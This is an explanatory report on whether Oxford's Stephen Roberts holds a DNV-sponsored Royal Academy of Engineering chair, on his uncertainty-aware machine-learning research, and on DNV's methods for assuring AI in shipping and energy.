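# Stephen Roberts, DNV and trustworthy AI in safety-critical industry: what the public record shows

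## Does Stephen Roberts hold a chair funded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and DNV?

No public page found by early December 2026 confirms that Stephen Roberts holds a research chair funded jointly by DNV and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the United Kingdom's national academy for engineers. Roberts is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford, where he works on statistical methods that attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. DNV is a Norwegian company that manages risk for industries such as shipping and energy and publishes guidance on industrial AI. Roberts did hold an earlier Academy chair, co-sponsored by the investment manager Man Group, and several biographies still list that title. A DNV chair is still possible, especially since the Academy's latest awards began only in September and October 2026.

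### Roberts, the Academy and DNV

Roberts has an undergraduate degree in physics and a doctorate in machine learning, and was on the faculty of Imperial College London before he moved to Oxford in 1999. According to his University of Oxford departmental biography, *Stephen Roberts*, he leads the Machine Learning Research Group, holds a professorial fellowship at Somerville College and co-directs the Oxford unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. He co-founded Mind Foundry, a machine-learning company that grew out of the university, and is its scientific adviser. He is also a director of the Oxford Martin School's programme on AI threat detection, according to the school's biography, *Professor Stephen Roberts*.

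Roberts is also a Fellow of the Academy, which can be confused with holding a research chair. The Academy elects Fellows as an honour, and Somerville College's *Somerville Fellow Professor Stephen Roberts elected Fellow of the Royal Academy* recorded his election as one of 50 that year. The "FREng" after his name shows only that he is a Fellow. A research chair is a post with a budget, a fixed term and a named project.

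DNV (2026) describes itself as an assurance and risk management company. Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that people can rely on a system for a stated use. The use must be stated because evidence that a collision-warning program works on the open sea in daylight does not show that it works in a crowded harbour at night. Assurance matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include the flight controls of an aircraft and the emergency shutdown system of a gas platform.

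The University of York's *Safe machine learning* describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a procedure York researchers wrote for building safety assurance into the development of machine-learning components. Developers use it to assemble an argument about the model, which then supports the safety case for the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

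### How the Academy's co-funded chairs work

The Royal Academy of Engineering established its Research Chairs and Senior Research Fellowships in 1986 and had funded 203 people through them by the time of one earlier cohort, according to its *New industry academia partnerships announced to address major engineering challenges*. Chairs go to existing professors, and fellowships to readers and lecturers. Applicants must find an industrial sponsor and agree on a joint project with it before applying. The Academy, the sponsor and the university share the cost.

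Under the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Research Chairs and Senior Research Fellowships 2024/25 Applicant guidance notes*, an award lasted five years, and the sponsor had to commit to all five. The Academy paid up to one third of 80% of the project's full economic cost, which includes salaries, overheads and the use of buildings, to a maximum of £45,000 a year, or £225,000 in total. A project reached that limit at a full cost of about £844,000. A large company had to contribute at least £250,000, in cash or in kind, and the university had to match the Academy's money and cover any shortfall.

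In return for its funding, the sponsor has some influence over the research subject. The Academy expects "use-inspired" research that meets the sponsor's needs, but it rules out consultancy work and wants the holder to make the results available for academic use. The size of the sponsor's contribution is one of the criteria the Academy uses to judge an application. A full-time holder should spend no more than four hours a week on teaching and administration.

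Each holder also sends the Academy an annual report on progress, team size, impact and dissemination. A mentor who is an Academy Fellow reviews it, then meets the holder, the head of department, Academy staff and someone from the sponsor. The holder of a DNV chair more than a year old would therefore have sent the Academy at least one report, though it may not be public.

The Royal Academy of Engineering has since made the scheme more generous. The new terms are in its *Research Chairs and Senior Research Fellowships 2025/26 Applicant guidance notes*.

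| | 2024/25 round | 2025/26 round |
|---|---|---|
| Length of award | 5 years | 5 years |
| Most the Academy pays | £225,000 | £450,000 |
| Least a large sponsor contributes | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| Least the university contributes | A match for the Academy's share | £225,000 |
| Deadline for applications | 12 September 2024 | 26 March 2026 |
| Interviews | December 2024 | 13–14 July 2026 |
| Start of awards | March–April 2025 | September–October 2026 |

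The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology pays for the Academy's share. From 2026 the scheme has one application round a year, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *About the scheme*. By December 2026, a chair from the 2024/25 round would have been running for more than eighteen months, long enough for announcements, job advertisements and updated biographies to appear. A chair from the following round would have been between one and three months old.

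### The chair that Roberts did hold

The Hedge Fund Journal and Hedgeweek, in *Royal Academy of Engineering and Man Group establish Research Chair*, both reported that the Academy and Man Group had appointed Roberts to a five-year Research Chair in Machine Learning at Oxford. The chair was intended to develop machine learning and data analysis for large-scale, real-world applications, including financial modelling.

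A system that monitors a financial market takes in so much data each second that it usually has to give up some accuracy to keep pace. Roberts set out to build more agile systems that would make the fullest use of the available bandwidth with the least loss of performance and precision. He also wanted to combine the many models then in use into "a coherent solution with multiple applications" that large systems could run in real time. He spoke of the need to manage uncertainty, a recurring theme in his other research. The stated aims did not include safety assurance. The sponsor's interest was openly commercial. Sandy Rattray, then chief executive of the group's trading business Man AHL, hoped the research would help the firm "deliver value to our clients".

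The chair's start date is less clear. Roberts was already running the Oxford-Man Institute, a joint venture of the university and Man Group in quantitative finance, when the sponsors announced the chair. He was the institute's director from 2015 to 2021, according to his departmental biography. A five-year chair that began in that period would have ended between 2020 and 2026, unless the Academy extended it.

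Several biographies of Roberts have kept the old title. Somerville College's report for 2023–24 still called him "RAEng-Man Professor of Machine Learning", as does an author biography on the finance site Risk.net, *Stephen Roberts*. *Prof Stephen Roberts*, a page on the website of HumBug, an Oxford project that detects mosquitoes by their sound, also gives the Man Group title. That page at least is out of date, because it describes him as the current director of the Oxford-Man Institute, a post he left in 2021. An Academy professorship listed beside Roberts's name is most probably the Man Group chair.

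### The search for a DNV chair

New Academy chairs are usually easy to find in public sources, because their titles include the sponsor's name and universities have good reason to publicise them. The University of Birmingham's *Birmingham sensing systems researcher awarded Royal Academy of Engineering Research Chair* announced Michail Antoniou's chair in distributed and connected radio-frequency sensing, whose title begins with the name of its sponsor, the defence company QinetiQ. Cranfield University's *Prestigious research chair role to advance aircraft landing systems* likewise announced Martin Skote's chair and named Airbus in its title. A similar notice from Oxford, the Academy or DNV would settle the question for Roberts, but none has come to light.

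His departmental biography, as it stood in early December 2026, mentions neither DNV nor any Academy chair. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the biography also omits the Man Group chair, which Roberts certainly held, though it includes a directorship that ended in 2021. The Oxford Martin School biography has the same gaps. *Oxford contributes to national report on sustainable AI*, a University of Oxford article about two contributors to a policy report, is slightly stronger evidence. It gives Eve Schooler's full title as a Royal Academy of Engineering Visiting Professor but calls Roberts simply Professor of Machine Learning. A writer who took care over one Academy title would probably have included another, although the article is evidence only for the time when it appeared.

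The Royal Academy of Engineering's own announcements are better evidence, since they come from the funder. One named seven new chairs and three fellowships, chosen from 27 applications. The list included an Oxford professor of machine learning, David Clifton, sponsored by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, but not Roberts, which rules him out of that cohort only. A later announcement covered five chairs and eight fellowships, but the archived copy is missing the list of names, so it isn't evidence either way. The archived version of the Academy's *Research awardees*, a directory with filters for programme and year, stops at 2024 and shows no names. No list of the chairs awarded in 2025 or 2026 has been found, and a DNV chair awarded in those years would be the most likely to have gone unnoticed.

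Funding a chair at a British university would be consistent with DNV's other academic sponsorship. The company collaborates with ten universities and sponsors professorships and doctoral students, according to DNV's *University relations*, which gives the University of Strathclyde's Maritime Safety Research Centre as its British example. DNV's 2026 account of its work on AI, *Shaping the future of AI assurance*, names the University of York, NASA and the University of California, Berkeley. Oxford is not mentioned, but DNV presents these partners as examples, not a complete list.

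Perhaps the best reason to doubt that Roberts holds such a chair is that DNV tends to publicize the research it funds. DNV (2025) issued a press release when it agreed to fund research on safe AI at Berkeley. When a group from the company visited York, DNV published the names and topics of two doctoral researchers it funds there, before either had started work. It would presumably also announce a professorship, for which the Academy would require at least £250,000 from a large sponsor. The lack of an announcement is some evidence against a chair that began in spring 2025 or earlier, but much weaker evidence against one that began in autumn 2026, when the contracts might be only weeks old and the partners might still be preparing their announcement.

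The chair is therefore unconfirmed, but not disproved. The Academy's lists for 2025 and 2026, or a notice from Oxford with the chair's exact title, could resolve the question. Until one of them appears, any description of what a DNV chair is for or has produced would be guesswork.

### Two Academy chairs on safe AI

Two other Academy chairs do have safe AI as their documented subject. The computer scientist Alessio Lomuscio received a Chair in Emerging Technologies in 2018, under a separate scheme that gives long-term support to researchers developing new technologies. The Academy describes his subject as mathematical methods for analysing and verifying AI systems, especially autonomous and robotic ones. Verification goes further than checking a sample of inputs for errors, because it means trying to prove that a system keeps to a stated rule for every input within some range. Even with a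 proof, someone still has to show that the rule captures what safety requires in practice.

Ben Glocker of Imperial College London holds the other, which belongs to the co-funded scheme. Kheiron Medical Technologies sponsors his chair, which is on the safe deployment of AI in medical imaging. An algorithm that reads scans well in one hospital may do worse in another because the patients differ or the staff acquire the images differently. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, Glocker's task is to develop safeguards that keep image analysis accurate and objective under such changes.

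## What does Roberts's research offer to safety-critical uses of machine learning?

Roberts's research offers ways to give a prediction a margin of error and use that margin to make decisions. His University of Oxford biography says he is particularly interested in machine-learning theory that helps create "robust, reliable and uncertainty-aware solutions" for real-world applications. His published work deals with failing sensors, sudden changes in behaviour and mistakes that are more serious than others, all of which operators of industrial plants also face. But the methods depend on assumptions about how the world behaves, and recent tests on engineering data show that the stated margins can be badly wrong when conditions fall outside those covered by the data.

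### Why a safety decision needs an error estimate

Suppose a program predicts that a pipe wall is 9.9 mm thick, and the pipe is unsafe below 8 mm. The pipe can stay in service if such predictions are nearly always within 0.1 mm of the truth, but someone should measure the wall if they are often wrong by 2 mm. The decision therefore depends on the likely error as well as the prediction. An average error from earlier tests helps only a little, because a model is usually more accurate on cases similar to its training data than on very different ones.

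The error estimate must also be right. A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated model gives a 2% chance of a thin wall at each of 1,000 places, about 20 of those walls will be thin. A model could be calibrated by giving every place the same average figure, but that wouldn't help anyone decide where to inspect. A useful model must also separate the riskier places from the safer ones.

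### How a Gaussian process works

Much of Roberts's work on uncertainty uses the Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance, based on how similar the new case is to past data. Before any readings arrive, the modeller chooses an expected value, a variance and a kernel, which is a formula for how closely the values at two places should move together. With most kernels, the correlation is near 1 for close neighbours and falls towards 0 with distance. Each reading shifts the predictions for similar places and reduces their variance. Far from every reading, predictions return to the starting value and variance.

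For a single reading, if the prior variance is 1, the variance of the measurement noise is 0.1, and the correlation between the two places is k, the reading has a total variance of 1.1. The predicted deviation from the expected value is k/1.1 times the observed deviation, and the remaining variance is 1 − k²/1.1. With many readings, the calculation has the same form, but matrices of correlations replace the single numbers.

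Here is an invented example. A pipe wall should be 10 mm thick, the prior standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1 mm, and a gauge at one place gives a reading 1.1 mm low. The model then makes these predictions for two other places:

| | Nearby (k = 0.9) | Far away (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted thickness | 9.1 mm | 9.9 mm |
| Standard deviation | 0.51 mm | 1.0 mm |
| Chance of being under 8 mm | 1.6% | 2.8% |

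The nearby wall is probably thinner, but the distant wall is more likely to be dangerously thin because the reading gives little information about its thickness. If a missed thin wall costs 50 times as much as an inspection, and an inspection always finds the fault, inspecting is worthwhile wherever the chance of a dangerously thin wall is above one in 50, or 2%. Only the distant wall is worth inspecting, but an engineer who went by predicted thickness alone would have picked the nearby one.

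The remaining variance does not depend on the reading. If the gauge had shown 6 mm, almost four standard deviations below the model's prediction, the standard deviation nearby would still be 0.51 mm. An operator can therefore work out how much a measurement would reduce the uncertainty before taking it. The weakness is that a very surprising reading gives the same stated uncertainty as an expected one, unless the modeller also uses the data to revise the kernel.

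### Choosing which sensor to read

In their 2008 conference paper *Towards Real-Time Information Processing of Sensor Network Data*, Osborne, Roberts and colleagues used this property to decide when to take readings from four weather stations on the south coast of England. They wanted to give firefighters and other emergency crews a picture of local conditions on a hand-held computer. Their Gaussian process learned how strongly the stations' readings were correlated and how long changes took to pass from one station to another. It took a new reading only when the uncertainty about some quantity reached a set limit, and it chose the station whose reading would delay the need for another the longest.

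In a test on about three days of recorded data, the method needed 119 readings to keep the uncertainty in tide height below 10 cm, whereas separate models for each station needed 358. The reduction for wind speed was much smaller, from 367 readings to 284, because one of the three working stations had little correlation with the others.

A harder test came during a northerly gale that pushed the tide unexpectedly low and cut the wireless link to several sensors. The separate model predicted the usual tide at Bramble Bank, but the joint model used the low water at another station to infer, correctly, that the tide was low there too. Industrial operators face the same difficulty when one event creates a danger and disables the instruments that would show it.

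*Real-time information processing of environmental sensor network data using Bayesian Gaussian processes* (Osborne, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) extended the tests to three networks of weather sensors. The method predicted better than both separate Gaussian processes and the Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity. One reservation about the earlier result is that the model's own estimate of uncertainty determined how many readings were needed. Osborne and colleagues plotted the predictions against the true tide but did not count how often the true tide fell inside the stated margin.

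### Predicting through sudden changes

A Gaussian process can fail badly when the thing it models starts to behave differently. Garnett, Osborne and Roberts showed this in *Sequential Bayesian Prediction in the Presence of Changepoints* (2009), using an artificial series whose fluctuations suddenly became larger and faster. A standard model, with settings fitted to the earlier data, then made predictions that were "very certain" but "very inaccurate".

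To address this, they treated the date and nature of the change as unknown. The model makes predictions under many possible dates, weights each by how well it fits the recent data, and averages them. On the artificial series, its predictions stayed accurate straight after the change, and its standard deviation grew about tenfold, in line with the larger fluctuations.

Garnett and colleagues also tried the method on real records. It found a change at about 720–722 in the Nile's lowest yearly water levels from AD 622 to 1284. Earlier analyses had also found evidence of a change around 722, and the conjectured cause is a new measuring device built in 715. The method identified the start of a seizure in brain recordings from a person with epilepsy. Detecting a change in how a pump vibrates is much the same statistical problem.

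The paper doesn't report how often the method raises a false alarm, which an operator would want to know. The Nile analysis suggested several further changes, which the researchers attributed to rough or unpredictable stretches of data. The user also has to specify in advance what kinds of change are possible. The journal version, *Sequential bayesian prediction in the presence of changepoints and faults* (2010), added one important kind, a fault in the sensor itself. *Active data selection for sensor networks with faults and changepoints*, by Osborne, Garnett and Roberts, combined this with the earlier work on choosing which readings to take, so that the choice can take a suspected fault into account. Researchers still draw on this work. For example, *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) cites the 2009 paper.

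### Mistakes of unequal cost

The inspection rule in the pipe example used a cost ratio of 50 to 1. In *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), Cobb, Roberts and Gal built such ratios into the training of a neural network. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each internal weight, where an ordinary network has one, and the spread in its answers indicates its uncertainty. Calculating that range exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually without regard to which mistakes matter most. Cobb, Roberts and Gal added a term to the training objective that favours accuracy where errors cost more. In their invented medical example, calling a severely diabetic patient healthy costs £100, and calling a healthy patient severely diabetic costs £45.

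They then tested the method on street scenes filmed from a car, with 367 images for training and 233 for testing. The network labelled every pixel, and the researchers gave extra value to pedestrians, cyclists and cars. With ordinary training, switching from the most probable label to the label with the best expected outcome raised the average value of the results from 0.619 to 0.676, although accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.1%. Adding the new training raised the average value further, to 0.685. Most of the gain therefore came from the decision rule, which an operator could apply to an existing model without retraining it if the model's probabilities were sound.

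The new training did more for the classes that mattered most. The overlap between the labelled area and the true area, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.28 to 0.39 for cars and from 0.06 to 0.13 for pedestrians. A score of 0.13 is still far too low for a self-driving car, but Cobb and colleagues offered the figures to compare training methods, not to present a competitive system.

### Roberts's current work

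These papers are eight to eighteen years old, and Roberts's recent work seems further from industrial safety. *OATML at ICML 2026* (Gal, Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) lists him as a co-author of MADE, a set of benchmark environments for "closed-loop" materials discovery, in which a program uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. Choosing an experiment this way has something in common with choosing which sensor to read.

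The Oxford Martin School lists the resilience of AI models among Roberts's current interests. The school's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection* describes plans for a tool that would continuously monitor AI systems for signs that an attacker has got in. This would matter to an industrial operator, but it is a security measure, and a model that no attacker has compromised can still be badly calibrated. No known paper by Roberts from 2025 or 2026 applies uncertainty methods to safety-critical industry.

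### When the error estimate is wrong

The strongest objection to relying on a model's stated uncertainty is that the model calculates it from its own assumptions. In the pipe example, suppose the engineer used the squared exponential, a common kernel, and assumed that similarity extends twice as far along the pipe as it really does. A single reading could not have revealed this mistake. The true correlation at the nearby point is then 0.66 instead of 0.9. With that correlation, the predicted thickness would be 9.3 mm, the standard deviation 0.78 mm and the chance of a dangerously thin wall 4.2%. The model gave 1.6%, so the engineer skipped a place that needed inspecting.

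Distribution shift, such as when a scan-reading algorithm is moved to a new hospital, causes errors of the same kind. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured how large these errors can be by comparing 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including data on ship turbines, aircraft engines and the strength of concrete. Each method had to produce intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time. The severe tests used conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as higher ship speeds or a new type of engine fault.

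The table gives the share of true values that fell inside the intervals, averaged over the seven datasets. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Split conformal prediction uses the model's errors on examples held back from training to set the width of its intervals.

| Method | Same conditions | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
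| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |

The Gaussian process held up better than most under severe shift, but largely because its intervals were so wide, spanning 56% of the full range of the data on average. On the ship-turbine data, one kernel produced intervals that contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole range, too wide to be useful. Choosing the kernel by its performance on the available data did not solve the problem. It changed coverage under severe shift by as much as 47 percentage points, raising it on one dataset and lowering it on another.

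Lawal and colleagues used standard Gaussian processes, without the allowance for changepoints that Roberts and his co-authors developed, so their benchmark tests only the basic method. Three of the seven datasets also came from simulators. The exact percentages will not apply to a given plant, but the cause of the failure will, because data from one set of conditions cannot show how quickly similarity declines in another.

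### Checks, monitoring and abstention

The usual reply to the objection is to check calibration before use, which helps if the test conditions resemble those in service. Developers often test on a random sample of their data, so the test conditions match the training conditions instead. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the data by whatever will change in service, such as speed, age or season, and keeping all the readings from one machine in the same set. When they let readings from the same aircraft engine into both training and calibration, the intervals narrowed, which made the model look more precise, but coverage on new engines fell by two to six percentage points.

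Other researchers have widened the intervals to allow for shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 clean images for calibration and 49,000 corrupted ones for testing. Standard conformal prediction failed at every level of corruption. Methods that allowed for shift covered more of the true answers, but all of them got worse as corruption increased, and users had to decide beforehand how much shift to expect. *Robustness quantification* (2025), from researchers at Ghent University, proposes measuring how much uncertainty a prediction can withstand before it changes. In their experiments, this measure kept working under shift while ordinary uncertainty estimates deteriorated, though they were testing their own method.

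A model can also abstain from making a prediction. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, one form of conformal prediction gave no finite interval when too few of its calibration examples resembled the new case. It abstained on 98% of cases in the five datasets where the severe test lay wholly outside the training range. Abstaining is probably right in those cases, but it leaves nearly every decision to an engineer, who needs some other basis for making it. The intervals the method did give could also be unreliable. On the concrete data, it answered only 3% of cases, and its intervals contained the true strength in 67% of those.

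Abstention works poorly when the inputs look normal but their meaning has changed. The benchmark included a model trained on a roadside air-quality sensor's readings from before December. In winter, almost all the inputs stayed within their earlier ranges, but the relation between the sensor's signal and the true carbon monoxide level had shifted. From December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true level only 69–74% of the time. They had contained it at least 93% of the time on held-out readings from before December, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that this would change.

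Detecting such a shift requires true values to compare with the predictions. Across every pairing of method and dataset in the benchmark, coverage tended to fall most where prediction errors had grown most, so a rise in errors is a useful warning. The changepoint method of Garnett and colleagues also depends on a steady supply of new measurements. A tide gauge provides one every few minutes, but a pipe wall is measured only when somebody inspects it. An operator who inspects only where the model predicts danger will never find the thin walls it has wrongly classed as safe. Operators should therefore also inspect some places chosen at random, even though the cost rule would leave them out.

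### Roberts on trust and explanation

Roberts has said little in public about trust in safety-critical industry. The most relevant source is *Explaining AI Explainability*, an undated interview on the blog of Mind Foundry, which he co-founded and advises. The company has a commercial interest in persuading customers that AI can be transparent. In the interview, Roberts says that transparency has to cover the data, the model and the inference drawn from them. He describes an interpretable model as one whose internal workings people can examine, and explainability as the moment when someone understands why a result makes sense. Asked whether most of today's models are explainable, he answers, "No, most are not."

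By this standard, the pipe model is interpretable but explains very little. An engineer can trace the prediction to one gauge reading and the weight k/1.1, and can dispute either. Neither identifies the cause of the thin wall, such as water collecting at a low point in the pipe. An engineer who knew the cause would also know where else to look and could judge whether the assumed correlation made sense.

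The University of Oxford podcast site lists two episodes with Roberts, one from 2015 on finding patterns with AI and one from 2018 on AI in banking. Neither is about safety-critical industry.

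## How does DNV propose to assure AI in energy and shipping?

DNV proposes that a company using AI in a ship, a power network or an offshore platform should state what it claims about the whole system, support each claim with evidence, and revisit the evidence whenever the system or its surroundings change. To keep the work manageable, DNV splits large systems into parts that different suppliers can assure separately. Its researchers have tried the method on an autonomous ferry, where it helps expose assumptions that a test of the AI alone could miss. But little independent evidence shows that the method prevents accidents, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can put a meaningful number on the confidence it produces.

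### The recommended practices

A DNV recommended practice is a guidance document that sets out a method and binds a company only where a contract or rule adopts it. On 31 October 2023, DNV (2023) announced nine new or updated recommended practices on data, sensors, algorithms, digital twins and the AI systems that depend on them. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical asset, such as a ship or turbine, that operators keep up to date with measurements.

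DNV gave the speed at which AI changes as its reason. Its certificates for conventional equipment normally last three to five years, because machinery wears out slowly. If a system learns from incoming data, each new data point could make its certificate obsolete. A model that stays fixed between updates changes less often, but the conditions around it can still drift away from its training data.

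The announcement does not list the nine practices by number. These six cover the subjects it mentions:

| Number | Title or subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| DNV-RP-0671 | Assurance of AI-enabled systems | September 2023 |
| DNV-RP-0665 | Assurance of machine learning applications | October 2023 |
| DNV-RP-A204 | Assurance of digital twins | October 2023 |
| DNV-RP-0497 | Assurance of data quality management | October 2023 |
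| DNVGL-RP-0317 | Assurance of sensor systems | February 2021 |
| DNV-RP-0510 | Data-driven algorithms and models | Update planned for early 2024 |

DNV's website gives the same number and title for the first practice, and its *AI training course* does so for the second. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates the machine-learning practice to October 2023 and lists the 73-page September 2023 edition of DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) as current. GlobalSpec's entry for sensors may be out of date, since the 2023 announcement also covered sensors.

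DNV also points out that the practice on AI-enabled systems appears in the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from DSIT, a British government department. According to the portfolio, inclusion is not an endorsement of the technique or the organisation behind it.

### An autonomous ferry, step by step

The best published example is *A modular risk concept for complex systems* by two DNV researchers, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), who worked on a self-navigating ferry. Their method extends the practice on AI-enabled systems and uses the same elements.

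The work starts with a claim, in this case that the ferry keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles. The claim is about the ferry because the AI's accuracy matters only through its effect on what the ferry does. *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, Operations Engineer's summary of DNV's practice, explains that the risk also depends on how much authority the AI has and how closely people supervise it. More supervision does not always reduce the risk, since software may do some tasks better or faster than a person.

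The team then identified the people with an interest in the ferry and assessed its operational risks from their points of view. Some of these people can be easy to overlook. McGeorge and Glomsrud give the example of robotaxis that have got in the way of emergency services, endangering people nowhere near the car. Interests can also conflict. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a DNV presentation on the practice, Hafver (2025) used the example of accuracy and privacy. More camera footage might help a ferry recognise small boats, but the people in the footage may object.

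The team used computer simulations of the ferry, scientific theory and established engineering practice as evidence. They rated their confidence in each piece of evidence and each step of the argument, and used software to trace that confidence up to the main claim. This attempt failed because a single argument for the whole ferry needed too many steps with too many connections between them, and because the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other all the details.

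McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore divided the argument into "assurance contracts". Each contract lists what a part of the system must achieve and the assumptions under which it must do so. The main contracts for navigation were roughly as follows:

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Predicted data on obstacles, and data on the ferry's own state |
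| Motion planning | A valid route and safe distance, all estimated obstacle data, data on the ferry's own state, and a positioning system that follows instructions | The ferry keeps a safe distance from obstacles |
| Positioning | A target arrives from motion planning | The ferry moves to the target |
| The ferry's deployer | None listed | A valid route and a safe distance setting |

Engineers can check each contract separately by asking whether its guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. They also check the connections between parts by asking whether one part could meet its guarantee while the part that relies on it still lacks what it needs.

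Even this outline shows how the checks can help. Taken literally, the planning contract assumes only that every estimate of an obstacle arrives. If the perception software overlooks a kayak, there is no estimate to pass on, so the assumption still holds even though the ferry may hit the kayak. A full contract would presumably close this gap, for example by requiring the software to detect nearly all floating objects above a certain size within a certain range. Engineers could then test whether it does. They would also need a reliable margin of error for each object's position, to know how much extra room the ferry should leave.

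The contracts also limit how much engineers must recheck when something changes. If the supplier retrains the perception software, engineers must check its guarantee again. If the guarantee still holds under the same assumptions, the arguments for planning and positioning can stay as they are. Moving the ferry to a harbour full of kayaks could invalidate the perception contract even if the software is unchanged. The contract makes this kind of change, called distribution shift, easier to notice because it states which obstacles the software was meant to handle.

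All this depends on someone identifying the right assumptions. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that checking whether the list is complete takes detailed knowledge of the technology. They present their work as a report of practical experience. It shows how engineers can organise such an argument, but includes no comparison to show whether the resulting ferry is safer.

### What the 2026 paper adds

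In March 2026 DNV published a position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, with almost the same title as its 2023 practice. Much of it restates the earlier approach, including the division into modules and the links between claims and evidence. It adds a framework with four levels: the AI component, the system that contains it, the setting in which people use it, and governance. Governance may be the biggest change, because the 2023 practice excludes the management systems and work processes of the organisations involved.

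The wider view reflects DNV's research on offshore energy. AGCC's *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI* reports DNV's conclusion that unpredictable interactions between people and AI are a greater threat to offshore safety than cyberattacks or equipment failures. Suppose a program has correctly dismissed a hundred false gas alarms. A control-room operator may stop checking its decisions and miss a real leak that the program dismisses. A test of the program would measure its error rate but not whether the operator had stopped checking.

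In the 2026 paper, DNV also connects assurance to MLOps, the routine engineering work of deploying, monitoring and updating machine-learning models. DNV wants companies to monitor systems in real time, update the evidence regularly and reassess the risks as conditions change. Monitoring catches some errors more easily than others. The ferry's operator can compare the predicted path of another vessel with the path it took a few seconds later. But if the system overlooks a kayak, there is no prediction to compare, so the operator would need another source of information, such as a second sensor or reports from the crew of a nearby boat.

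### DNV's own research on uncertainty

DNV also uses Gaussian processes, the method behind much of Roberts's work, to study the loads on marine structures. Two of its researchers, Amandine Kaiser and Sebastian Winter, spoke about this at a seminar at the company's headquarters on 23 June 2025, according to DNV's *Industrial AI for Safety-Critical Systems Seminar* (2025).

Flovik, Winter and Agrell (2025), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Efficient Estimation of Structural Response Distributions*, estimated the 100th-highest load that a structure would experience in 25 years, or 219,000 hours. Because waves are partly random, they simulated the whole period 100 times. This took about 22 million runs and was possible only because their simulator was simplified. They then trained Gaussian processes on 4,000 combinations of wave height, wave period and wind speed to predict the spread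 of loads in each, and used the predictions in place of the simulator.

The results were close to those of the full simulation, but they depended on which statistical distribution the researchers assumed for the loads. The Weibull distribution came closest, but its estimate was too low, which is the dangerous direction. The Rayleigh estimate was too high, about equal to the true 80th-highest load. The model's stated uncertainty does not account for a poor choice of distribution or kernel. Flovik and colleagues suggest trying several reasonable distributions and using one of the more cautious answers.

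Winter, Agrell and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Term Structural Reliability Estimation with Non-Gaussian Stochastic Models*, proposed choosing each new simulation by how much it should reduce the uncertainty in the final estimate. They expected to need about 5,000 runs of the fast model per estimate, compared with 220,000 for the direct method. They had not yet tested this, and they warned that small errors would grow, because the calculation multiplies the chance of getting through one hour by itself about 219,000 times. If the chance of exceeding some load is one in a million each hour, the chance of exceeding it in 25 years is about 20%. An engineer who put the hourly chance at three in a million would get 48%.

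NASA has similar problems with rare events and sparse data. In early 2025 the two organisations ran a public competition, which DNV (2024) had announced the previous December. *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Agrell, Crespo and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, in which teams received a simulator of an unnamed physical system and a limited number of observations. They had to estimate the probabilities of inputs that varied at random, as wind does, and work out a range for inputs with a fixed but unknown value, such as the stiffness of an unmeasured joint.

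One task was to find the best-performing settings that kept the chance of failure below one in 1,000, and then one in 10,000, at *every* value in that range. A limit on the average over the range would have been easier to meet, but it could hide a value at which the system often fails. At least one outside team used Gaussian processes in its answer, described in *Adaptive Gaussian Process-Based strategies for Solving the NASA-DNV UQ Challenge 2025* (Demange-Chryst, Bartoli and colleagues).

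No DNV document found by early December 2026, including the three papers, cites Roberts or names him as a contributor, so there is no established link between his research and DNV's guidance. The seminar programme does not list him, and DNV's *Research partnerships* mentions neither him nor Oxford. Roberts and DNV have both chosen new observations by how much they would reduce uncertainty, but this is a common Bayesian technique and does not suggest that either drew on the other.

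### Research with York and Berkeley

DNV's largest documented university project on AI assurance is with the University of York. The four-year, £750,000 project is called "A Star to Steer By", according to DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*. York researchers led by Ibrahim Habli are developing assurance case patterns for ships that navigate with AI. A pattern is a reusable outline of an argument, so the next ferry team might not have to write its own from scratch. DNV's role is to check that the safety requirements are practical for operators and regulators. One of the two doctoral students it funds will work on these patterns and the other on AI that uses world models, according to DNV's *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits*.

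Habli also spoke at the June 2025 seminar, about York's BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes it as a way to build a safety case for a whole system, including the people and organisations around the AI.

The Berkeley project deals more with the evidence for such arguments. It covers embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots, drones or vehicles. Murat Arcak's team plans to develop tools that test how a finished system performs under stress and in unexpected conditions, and to look for situations where it might fail. DNV said the work would extend earlier research on autonomous ships to drones, which move in three dimensions and have less time to react. DNV also planned to station one of its researchers in nearby Oakland from November 2025.

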